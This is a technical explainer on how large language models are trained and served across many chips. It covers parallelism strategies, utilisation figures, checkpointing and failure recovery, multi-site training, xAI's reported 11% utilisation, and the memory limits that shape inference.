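In data parallelism, each chip has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of tokens used for one parameter update. The chips then average their gradients so that every copy receives the same update.

They often do this with a ring all-reduce. Suppose four chips each hold P bytes of gradients, cut into four pieces. In each round, every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds it to its own. After three rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece. In three more rounds, the chips pass the finished pieces around the ring. Each chip has then sent six pieces of P/4 bytes. With d chips, the total is:

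bytes sent per chip = 2P × (d − 1) / d

For large d this is close to 2P, so adding chips reduces how much each one has to compute but not how much it has to send. The table shows the effect for a model of 4 billion parameters with 16-bit gradients and a batch of 16 million tokens. Every second, each chip does 400 trillion useful operations and sends 50 billion bytes.

| Chips | Tokens per chip | Computation | All-reduce | Shortest possible step |
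|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.96 s | 0.32 s | 0.96 s |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.24 s | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |

A chip can send the gradients of the last layers while it computes those of earlier ones, so an exchange adds little time if the computation lasts long enough. With 4,000 chips, the computation is too short to cover the whole exchange. Even if the two overlap perfectly, four times as many chips train the model only three times as fast, and their arithmetic units are idle a quarter of the time.

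A larger batch would give each chip more work, but beyond a certain size, extra tokens barely improve the adjustment to the model's weights. Developers therefore cannot keep enlarging the batch as they add chips. In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 6,144 sequences, and model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) fell from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288.

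Efficiency falls much less if the batch grows with the cluster. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues report in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) that an NVIDIA model of 2 trillion parameters kept 98% of its throughput per chip when they increased the batch along with the cluster, from 4,096 to 12,288 chips. This is called weak scaling, and it gives little indication of how much faster a given model would finish training.

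Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every chip stores the same parameters. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip keeps only a fraction of them. Just before using a layer, it collects the rest of that layer's parameters from the other chips, and it discards them afterwards. By Fan and colleagues' count, this moves 1.5 times as much data as an all-reduce, and more if the chips process their share of the batch in several portions. But chips can fetch parameters early, since these do not depend on the computation in progress. Developers can also limit the sharding to groups of chips. For Arcee's Trinity Large model, engineers used groups of 128 on a cluster of 2,048 B300 chips, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The cluster therefore held 16 complete copies of the parameters.

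### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Eight chips might each hold an eighth of a matrix's columns and multiply the same tokens by their own slice. They then combine their partial results, typically after attention and again after the feed-forward part of each layer. The next multiplication depends on the combined results, so the exchange is hard to overlap with computation.

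As a tensor-parallel group grows, each chip does less of the arithmetic but sends about the same amount of data. The matrix slices also become too small to multiply efficiently. Engineers therefore usually limit tensor parallelism to chips that share fast links. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *MegaScale-MoE* that extending it across servers could push communication above 50% of the running time.

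Fan and colleagues derive how many chips should share each matrix if the aim is to minimise communication time:

best group size = √(1.2 × (w / s) × (fast bandwidth / slow bandwidth))

Here w is the intermediate width of the feed-forward part and s is the number of tokens per chip. With a width of 32,768 and links that differ in speed by a factor of 18, the best tensor-parallel group size is about 7 for 16,384 tokens per chip and 26 for 1,024. Spreading a fixed batch over more chips leaves fewer tokens on each, so it calls for more tensor parallelism. The formula ignores the overlap of communication with computation. Overlap favours sharded data parallelism because chips can fetch parameters in advance.

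For very long documents, engineers also split the sequence itself across chips, a method called context parallelism. If each chip took one consecutive part of equal length, chips with later parts would do more work, because later tokens attend to more predecessors. To balance the work, Reflection cut each document into twice as many parts as there were chips and paired early parts with late ones. With four chips, the first took parts 1 and 8, the second 2 and 7, and so on.

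### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first stage, a chip or group of chips, runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next stage. The stages exchange little data, so this works over slow links. But if the whole batch moved through as one block, only one stage would be busy at a time. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches, which follow each other through the stages.

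Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage needs one unit of time per micro-batch. The last stage receives its first micro-batch after p − 1 units and then works for m units. The whole pass takes m + p − 1 units, and each stage works for m of them:

idle fraction = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass runs through the stages in reverse and has the same idle fraction. With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, each stage is idle for 7 of 39 time units, or 18%. Adding pipelines without increasing the total batch size makes each one less efficient, and a fixed batch limits data parallelism too. If the developer doubles the number of pipelines, each gets only 16 micro-batches and its stages are idle 30% of the time.

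In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reduced this loss by interleaving. Each chip holds several small groups of layers from different parts of the model, so the first micro-batch reaches the last chip sooner. With v groups per chip, the idle fraction falls to (p − 1) / (vm + p − 1). In the example, six groups per chip reduce it from 18% to 3.5%, but this requires more transfers. Interleaving raised throughput by over 10%. The team combined it with data and tensor parallelism to train a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of their peak rate.

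Pipelines also require each stage to store intermediate results for several micro-batches, and an uneven division of the layers leaves some stages waiting for others. Fan and colleagues developed software that trains without a pipeline. It shards the parameters and schedules the fetching separately for each matrix multiplication, whereas earlier software often fetched a whole block of the model at once. On a model similar to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 1.27–1.31 times as fast as a tuned combination of methods that included a pipeline.

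### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each layer with experts, a small component called the router selects the experts for each token. The chips send the tokens to those experts, then send the results back. The backward pass requires the same two exchanges.

Uneven routing leaves chips idle because they all have to wait for the one with the most tokens. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes training on up to 12,288 GPUs in which the MFU of two existing systems fell sharply whenever routing became uneven. The new system avoided these drops, averaged 32.9% MFU, and was about 1.14 times as fast as one of the two existing systems. DeepSeek makes the routing itself more even by adding a small bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

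Whether computation can hide the traffic depends on the size of the experts. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, a token is a list of h numbers and an expert has an internal width of d. An expert does 6hd operations on each token it receives. The chips transfer 3h bytes for that token, one per number on the way to the expert and two per number on the way back. The ratio is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for the larger version of the model. At full speed, the arithmetic lasts long enough to hide the transfers only if the chip's peak operations per second, divided by its link bandwidth in bytes per second, is at most 2d.

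Each GB300 in Reflection's systems has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. That is 2,500 operations for every byte the chip can send over NVLink, so the transfers can finish while the chip computes. Over the network between racks, it is 45,000 operations per byte, and the transfers would take about seven times as long as the experts' arithmetic. This is a strong reason to keep the experts of one layer inside a rack.

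Even when there is enough computation to cover the time spent on transfers, the chips need a schedule that overlaps the two. DeepSeek divides the experts into waves, so that a chip can compute one wave while the tokens for the next arrive. A single kernel handles both the computation and the transfers. This made inference 1.50–1.73 times as fast as strong baselines that don't combine them in one kernel.

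### ByteDance's MegaScale and its successor

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built MegaScale to train models on more than 10,000 NVIDIA A100-generation chips. A test with a 175-billion-parameter model used tensor parallelism within groups of eight chips, eight-stage pipelines, and data parallelism across the rest. On 12,288 chips, MegaScale reached 55.2% MFU, compared with 41.2% for NVIDIA's open-source Megatron-LM. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

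Much of the improvement came from hiding communication. For example, MegaScale cuts large matrix multiplications into pieces and transfers the data for one piece while the chip computes another. But the comparison flatters the software, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the model. They computed the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, and let each token attend only to nearby ones. A breakdown on 256 chips shows where the gains came from:

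| Change | Gain in MFU (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two changes to the model | 5.6 |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 6.2 |
| Faster kernels, data loading and other fixes | 2.8 |
| Batch three times as large | 3.0 |
| Total (from 47.7% to 65.3%) | 17.6 |

On 12,288 chips there were 192 copies of the model, so each pipeline received 32 sequences per step. If every sequence is one micro-batch, interleaving with six groups per chip leaves the pipeline idle 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% on 3,072 chips, where each pipeline received 128 sequences. The extra idle time would explain about two-fifths of the drop in MFU from 59.1% to 55.2%. Most of the rest probably comes from communication that the chips could no longer overlap with computation.

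Small delays on some chips can also slow a synchronised run across thousands of them. In one ByteDance run, MFU declined gradually although each chip computed as fast as before. Some chips were starting the gradient exchange late, and all the others had to wait. This happened partly because the chips' programs paused at random moments to clear unused data from memory. Reflection later avoided these staggered pauses by making all the programs clear unused data at the same time, once every 50 steps.

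Mixture-of-experts models made communication a bigger problem. In one of ByteDance's models, it took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of training time overall. In MegaScale-MoE, Jin and colleagues replaced tensor parallelism within each server by distributing whole experts across the eight chips and dividing the attention work by sequence instead of slicing its matrices. In the main test, each token went to 3 of 32 experts, so expert traffic fell to roughly three-eighths of what tensor parallelism would need. Attention traffic fell to about a quarter. They also sent gradients between servers in 16 bits instead of 32.

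The system trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 H800 chips at 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times Megatron-LM's 747,000. The batch size was again fixed, so going from 240 to 1,440 chips left each pipeline with a sixth as many micro-batches, and MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%. ByteDance has since used the system for most of its large mixture-of-experts training, including a run of several months on more than 10,000 chips.

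### DeepSeek-V3 and DualPipe

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with US export rules. The H800's total NVLink bandwidth in both directions was 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Zhao and colleagues explain that this made tensor parallelism too slow for training. DeepSeek instead used 16-stage pipelines and spread each layer's experts across 64 chips in eight servers.

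The tokens then had to cross the network between servers, and moving them took about as long as the computation. The router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and DeepSeek first restricted it to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, then travels over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts. This at least halves the network traffic for a token whose eight experts would otherwise have been in eight different servers.

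The second remedy was a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another on the same chip. Each pass alternates between computation (attention and the experts) and communication (sending tokens to the experts and sending results back). DualPipe lines up the two passes so that one computes while the other communicates. Communication would otherwise have taken about half the time, so overlapping all of it with computation could nearly double the speed.

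DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle periods. According to DeepSeek's formulas, a chip in a 16-stage pipeline would be idle for the time of 45 forward passes per step under a standard schedule and 14 under DualPipe. This assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and that half of that time goes into computing gradients for the parameters.

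The method requires each chip to store two copies of its parameters, though the extra memory is manageable because the experts are spread across so many chips. It also uses up to 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors for communication, which leaves them unavailable for the model's arithmetic.

Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds, during which the pipeline was idle for 2.1 seconds. MFU was 43.7% counting all pairs of tokens in attention, and 38.9% counting only the pairs that a language model needs. Both figures use the 16-bit peak rate, although most multiplications ran in 8-bit arithmetic.

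### Beam, the best-documented run of 2026

Reflection trained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips. Beam has 256 experts and uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. The larger NVLink racks allowed a simpler layout than DeepSeek's. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept each layer's attention slices and experts within a single rack. Slower exchanges, such as those for data parallelism, ran between racks.

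Computation and communication can interfere with each other even when the schedule overlaps them. In one case, the kernel that rescales the values between layers occupied so many multiprocessors that the communication kernels could not run at the same time. Switching to a different version of this kernel shortened each training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Even so, Beam's steady MFU of 21% meant only about 470 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Fan and colleagues' 2-trillion-parameter model reached 13.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 12,288 GB300s, or about 1,060 trillion per chip. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the precision may too, but it suggests that Beam was well below what the hardware allows.

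MFU fell further in later training on longer texts, to 13.7% with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this drop may be because the MFU calculation leaves out the attention term.

### Lower utilisation, more learning

Mixture-of-experts models tend to have low MFU, partly because each expert receives small batches. The chips also do little arithmetic for each token compared with the data they move for it. Routing and sorting tokens uses memory bandwidth but adds almost no useful operations.

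Jin and colleagues trained the same mixture-of-experts model on three types of NVIDIA chip and found that MFU was lower on those with higher peak rates. The slowest chip, the H20, has a peak of 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H800. An H800 with an MFU above 15% therefore does more useful work than an H20 running at its full peak rate.

Zhao and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per training token, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's run, each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second. Even at an impossible MFU of 100%, the same chip training Llama could process at most 404 tokens per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 810 in 8-bit arithmetic.

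To match DeepSeek-V3's progress per chip-hour, a perfectly efficient 16-bit Llama run would have to learn almost four times as much from each token. Tokens per second would be a poor measure if the mixture-of-experts model learned much less from each token, but Zhao and colleagues consider such models comparable to dense ones or better, at about a tenth of the computation. The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is not a controlled experiment, because the two models also differ in their data and training methods. The architecture's true advantage could be much smaller than tenfold and still outweigh the loss of MFU.

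A developer who only maximised MFU could make bad choices, because MFU doesn't measure how much the model learns. Doubling the width of every expert doubles its arithmetic but leaves the traffic unchanged, so MFU would rise even if the model learned little from the extra operations. A larger batch also raises MFU, but the model may learn less from each token. ByteDance checked for this on a 13-billion-parameter model and found that training with a batch four times as large and a different optimiser reached the same loss after about 250 billion tokens.

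## Failures, mixed hardware and distant sites

In a synchronous run, every update needs the gradients from all the chips, so no chip can get far ahead of the slowest. A chip that stops working therefore stops the whole run, and one that slows down can slow the whole run. If one chip in 10,000 overheats and runs at 90% of its normal speed, the other 9,999 wait for it at every step, and the whole run slows to about 90%. The run loses about as much computing power as it would if 1,000 chips were removed, so it would be faster to remove the slow chip and continue with the other 9,999.

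Large clusters fail often even when each part is reliable. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The run was interrupted every 3.1 hours on average, although that is only one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run, but that interval corresponds to 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones.

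### How often to save

After a failure, the run restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats everything it did since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but training may have to pause for each one. Suppose a checkpoint pauses training for a time c, the run trains for a time T between checkpoints, and failures come once every M on average. Developers then lose time in two ways:

- Checkpoints take up a share c / T of the time.
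- A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes T / 2. This happens once every M, which makes the share T / (2M).

share of time lost = c / T + T / (2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their product is always c / (2M), and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting c / T equal to T / (2M) gives:

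best interval = √(2 × c × M)

smallest share lost = √(2 × c / M)

John Young published this approximation in 1974. For Llama 3's failure rate and checkpoints that take one minute to save, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the loss about 10%. The table also shows a cluster with ten times as many chips, which would fail ten times as often if each chip were just as reliable.

| Chips | Time between failures | Pause per checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost |
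|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 min | 1 min | 19 min | 10% |
| 163,840 | 18.6 min | 1 min | 6 min | 33% |
| 16,384 | 186 min | 1 s | 2.5 min | 1.3% |
| 163,840 | 18.6 min | 1 s | 47 s | 4.2% |

With one-minute checkpoints, ten times as many chips would do only about 7.5 times as much useful work. The formula slightly overstates the loss when failures are this frequent, but it leaves out restart time. Wan and colleagues found that restarting a large job on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes, even after engineers had found the fault.

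If every failure causes 10 minutes of downtime, the smaller cluster is down 5% of the time and the larger one 35%. With this downtime included, the larger cluster does only about five times as much useful work as the smaller one. Downtime grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, while the loss from checkpoints grows with the square root of that number, so fast restarts matter even more than fast checkpoints on very large clusters.

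### Google's goodput

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the goodput of two Gemini training runs. This measure is close to the runtime part of Google's fleet-wide goodput, so a run can have 97% goodput and still have a low MFU.

For its first Gemini models, Google stopped relying on checkpoints in storage. Data parallelism already requires several copies of the model, so after a failure the run could recover from an intact copy in other chips' memory. According to *Gemini* (2023), this raised the goodput of the largest training job from 85% to 97%. The same chips did 14% more useful work, and better recovery could add at most another 3%.

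Gemini 2.5's training was harder to keep running because it spanned several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. Jouppi and colleagues give its goodput as 93%. When a few machines failed, Google's software dropped the affected slice, a group of chips that work together, and continued with the other slices instead of waiting for a replacement as it had before.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this reduced the time lost per interruption from at least 10 minutes to tens of seconds. The run then continued at about 97% of its normal speed until the failed slice recovered. If a repair takes 10 minutes, the run might lose 30 seconds to the switch and the equivalent of another 18 seconds to the missing slice.

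The network hardware also helps operators work around failures. Since TPU v4, Google has built its pods from cubes of 64 chips connected through optical switches. Small movable mirrors in these switches direct light from one fibre to another, so operators can replace a faulty cube with any other in the pod without touching a cable. Before this, a job needed a block of neighbouring chips that all worked.

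The main risk is the host computers, each of which controls four TPUs. A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 512 work at a given moment is 60%. Ironwood, the TPU generation of 2025, has 144 cubes in a pod. Four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 of them and leave 16 as spares. If the spares stay idle, 11% of the pod is unused, which lowers the allocation rate but not the jobs' goodput.

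### ByteDance's ByteRobust

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for finding and handling failures. In three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs of all sizes:

| Type of incident | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear error signal | 72% | Chip errors, full disks, network faults |
| Failure without one | 11% | Jobs that hang, slow down or produce invalid numbers |
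| Deliberate restart | 17% | Engineers changing the code or data |

Engineers usually notice a clear failure within about a minute and find its source in 2 to 15 minutes. Hangs are harder to detect and trace because every machine is waiting and none reports an error. Standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before it times out. In one case, engineers then needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause by hand.

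ByteRobust looks for a small group of suspect machines rather than the exact fault. When a job hangs, it records what the programs on each machine are doing. Most of these records are identical. The few that differ usually come from machines in the same parallel group, such as one pipeline, and ByteRobust removes the entire group.

In a job with 9,600 GPUs, this might remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Losing seven healthy machines for a full day wastes 168 machine-hours, while a longer search that keeps all 1,200 machines idle for an hour wastes 1,200.

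ByteRobust takes replacement machines from a small pool of standbys that have already passed their checks and loaded the software. ByteDance sizes this pool to be large enough in 99% of cases, which takes four standbys for a job on 1,024 machines. If engineers only want to change the code, they can keep the same machines and software environment. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, changing the code this way took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for requeuing the whole job.

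Checkpoints take almost no training time in this system. Each machine copies its part of the model to ordinary memory while the GPUs keep computing, and sends a second copy to another machine. The second machine is always outside the first one's parallel groups, so removing a whole group does not destroy both copies. On 16,384 GPUs, a checkpoint paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the standard method in Megatron-LM. ByteDance could save after every step and lose less than 1% of its throughput.

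ByteDance trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months. Up to 97% of the time was productive, although this share fell slightly late in the run when engineers introduced new code for long texts. The system resolved 175 incidents. If 97% of the whole run had been productive, it would have lost about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per incident.

A one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model had more than twice as many incidents per day and a somewhat lower productive share. These models need more custom code, which engineers changed more often.

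Some of these restarts saved more time than they took. ByteDance started both runs with simple code and installed faster versions as training went on, which raised MFU by a factor of 1.25 for the dense model and 1.58 for the mixture-of-experts model. Avoiding restarts to protect goodput would have saved a few percent but given up these much larger gains.

### Silent errors

A defective chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In a synchronous run, one wrong gradient enters the average and changes every copy of the model.

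Such errors are rare on a single chip, but Google expected them to affect Gemini's training every week or two. On large runs before Gemini 2.5, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have used bad data. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults in ByteDance's clusters.

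Both companies look for the faulty chip by repeating calculations. Google's training software is deterministic, so the same step on the same data must give exactly the same numbers, and a different result points to a hardware fault. Google also tests idle machines for silent errors, and Ironwood's matrix units contain circuits that run such tests before the chip enters service.

ByteRobust can find one bad machine among many with two rounds of tests. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty:

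1. The system divides them into six groups of consecutive numbers, and each group runs a small version of the training job. The error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15.
2. It forms six new groups, this time putting together machines whose numbers leave the same remainder after division by 6. The error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so the system removes it.

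This works only if the fault occurs again during the tests. ByteDance keeps it as a last resort, and in 19 of its largest jobs only 1.2% of failures needed it. Simpler responses were usually enough. Removing a machine that monitoring had already identified resolved 33% of failures, and restarting without any change resolved 23%. But runs with invalid numbers, a common symptom of silent errors, took 71 minutes to fix on average, while the most common type of GPU error took about a minute and a half.

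### One run across several sites

Developers may increasingly want to spread a training run over several data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months, probably around 2027. A longer run would make little sense, because a developer could get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms. To keep increasing the computation in each run at the same rate, developers would then need to add chips faster, and a single site may not have enough.

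Distance adds latency, the delay before data arrives. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. That is far too slow for tensor parallelism, because a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would add 2 seconds of delay to each micro-batch. Data parallelism exchanges gradients only once per step, and a step usually takes seconds, so a few milliseconds hardly matter.

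Bandwidth is the bigger problem for data parallelism. The 16-bit gradients of a dense model with 500 billion parameters take up 1 TB. Even if two sites each add up their own gradients and exchange only the totals, each must send 1 TB per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link has to carry 800 gigabits per second, even when the transfer overlaps perfectly with computation. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 80 seconds, and the chips would be idle for most of that time.

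Gemini 2.5 shows that a company with a fast enough network can train synchronously across data centres. Its goodput was 93%, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0, but Google also used more chips for Gemini 2.5, so the difference does not measure the effect of distance alone.

### Exchanging less often

Developers with slower links can let each site work alone for longer. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It works in rounds:

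1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for many steps, for example 500. Chips exchange gradients only with others at the same site.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, adding some momentum from earlier rounds.
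5. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The average change is −0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The second optimiser adjusts the size of this change according to its settings and the direction of the changes in previous rounds.

The sites still send the same amount of data per exchange, but 500 times less often. For the 500-billion-parameter model, sending 1 TB every 5,000 seconds requires an average of only 1.6 gigabits per second. A short delay at one site also matters less, because the others wait for it only at the end of a round instead of at every step. They can avoid that wait too if the method allows slower sites to take fewer steps.

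The copies can drift apart, so their average may be worse than a model that received every update. In the original experiments, on models with up to 400 million parameters, eight copies that synchronised every 500 steps did about as well as synchronous training with a batch eight times as large. An ordinary run with eight times as many updates gave a better model but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore mainly removes communication and does not get around the limit on useful batch size.

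In 2025, Google researchers followed this with a study of models with up to 10 billion parameters. Using more copies increased the loss, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. With two copies, models of 4 and 10 billion parameters did slightly better than with ordinary data parallelism. This is encouraging for a developer with two or three large sites, who needs only a few copies, but less so for projects that want to combine hundreds of small sites.

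Published training runs over the internet have been much smaller than leading companies' runs. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100s on three continents. Covenant-72B, one of the largest such models published by 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with a related method. By the 6N rule, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of what Beam needed. No public result shows how much these methods would reduce model quality at the scale of the largest models.

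### xAI and the 11% figure

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has one of the largest collections of GPUs in the industry and became the best-known example of poor utilisation in 2026. SpaceX had acquired the company in February. That spring Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken over as xAI's president, sent staff a memo about a reorganisation. In the memo he called the training performance of xAI's computing "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

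The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. A researcher at a rival called the 11% figure appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%.

xAI's target was 50%, with no known deadline, according to Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. Going from 11% to 50% would have given xAI 4.5 times as much useful work. To get the same increase from new hardware at the old MFU, it would have needed about 1.8 million more GPUs.

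Wccftech's headline turns the figure into the share of GPUs that xAI was using, which is a different quantity. All 500,000 GPUs could have been busy at an MFU of 11%. But the number may also have been an average over every GPU the company owned, including idle ones. In that case, several situations would give the same result:

| Share of GPUs running jobs | MFU of those jobs | Average over all GPUs |
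|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 27.5% | 40% | 11% |

In the first case xAI would need better training software, and in the last it would mostly need more jobs to run. The Information mixes the two. It gives the standard meaning of MFU but attributes low utilisation partly to "bursty" research, in which teams use many GPUs for an experiment and then few while they study the results. Idle time between experiments lowers an average over all GPUs but does not affect the MFU of the jobs that run.

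MFU also depends on which peak rate is used. If xAI divided by the 8-bit peak while training in 16-bit arithmetic, its MFU against the usual 16-bit peak would have been about 22%.

Wccftech's figures for Meta (43%) and Google (46%) are probably not company-wide averages. They match the best MFU that Meta published for Llama 3 and the 46.2% that Google published for PaLM in 2022, each of which describes a single well-tuned run. NVIDIA's review of its internal clusters found an average training MFU of about 20%, and Beam averaged 18% including restarts. Compared with these averages, 11% is still low, but by a factor of about two rather than four.

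Later reports gave more specific causes. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reported for Bloomberg that the company had planned to train its most advanced models across three sites together. Engineers ran into latency problems when they connected Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, to two others more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment made the latency worse. Ludlow's sources also mentioned Colossus 1's mix of NVIDIA Hopper chips (H100 and H200), newer Blackwell chips and some older accelerators. The company eventually leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

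Distance alone is a weak explanation. A signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across data centres. Slow or overloaded links could still have caused long delays, as Ludlow's mention of ageing equipment suggests. But such delays would affect only jobs that ran across the sites, not the many experiments that fit within one.

The mix of chips probably explains even less. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which counted roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If a synchronous run gave every chip equal work, the GB200s would wait for the others.

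The H200 has the same 16-bit peak rate as the H100, and Blackwell chips have a little more than twice that rate. If all 220,000 chips ran at the pace of an H100, they would deliver about 90% of their combined peak. That would reduce an MFU of 40% to 36%, which is far above 11%. Engineers can also avoid much of this loss by giving faster chips more work or running separate jobs on each type. Tom's Hardware attributes the 11% to Colossus 1 and its mixed chips, but The Information gave the figure for all of xAI's GPUs.

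The most likely remaining cause is software. Wccftech blames immature training and networking software for leaving GPUs waiting for data. Nicolls's promise of a significant improvement within two months fits a software problem better than a hardware one, since replacing a network or tens of thousands of chips would normally take longer. But without knowing how xAI calculated its MFU, outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from slow jobs and how much from idle GPUs.

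Pressure to raise such a number can also make it less informative. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short online summary of The Information's reporting, mentions that some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look higher. This is weak evidence, but any utilisation measure has this problem. A repeated test can run as efficiently as the first, so even a correctly calculated MFU would count its operations as useful.

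Utilisation remained a concern at the company in the following months. Elon Musk reportedly asked engineers to justify their use of computing resources and warned that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The November article gives no newer MFU figure, so it is unclear how close xAI has come to 50%.

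## Serving models to users

A finished model often runs on the same kinds of chips that were used to train it, but while it writes answers, the chips spend most of their time reading from memory.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 70 GB and just fits on one H100. The chip reads memory at 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. In prefill, one such read serves all the tokens of the prompt. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take 141 milliseconds at the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. This is much longer than the read, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill here.

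During decode, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model makes a separate pass through all its parameters for every token. For a single user, the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per token, but reading the parameters from memory takes 21 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Several requests can share one read. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. Each request in the batch adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so at about 300 requests the arithmetic takes as long as the read. Up to that point, extra requests add almost no time, and the chip's output could rise from 48 to about 14,000 tokens per second.

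Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens go to different experts, so a large batch may require reading nearly all the parameters, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an expert receives on average 1/32 of the batch. To give every expert 300 tokens, the operator would need about 9,600 requests at once.

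### The KV cache

Memory usually runs out long before the batch gets that large. To write the next token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recomputing them every time would be very wasteful, so the server keeps them in the KV cache. Its size follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

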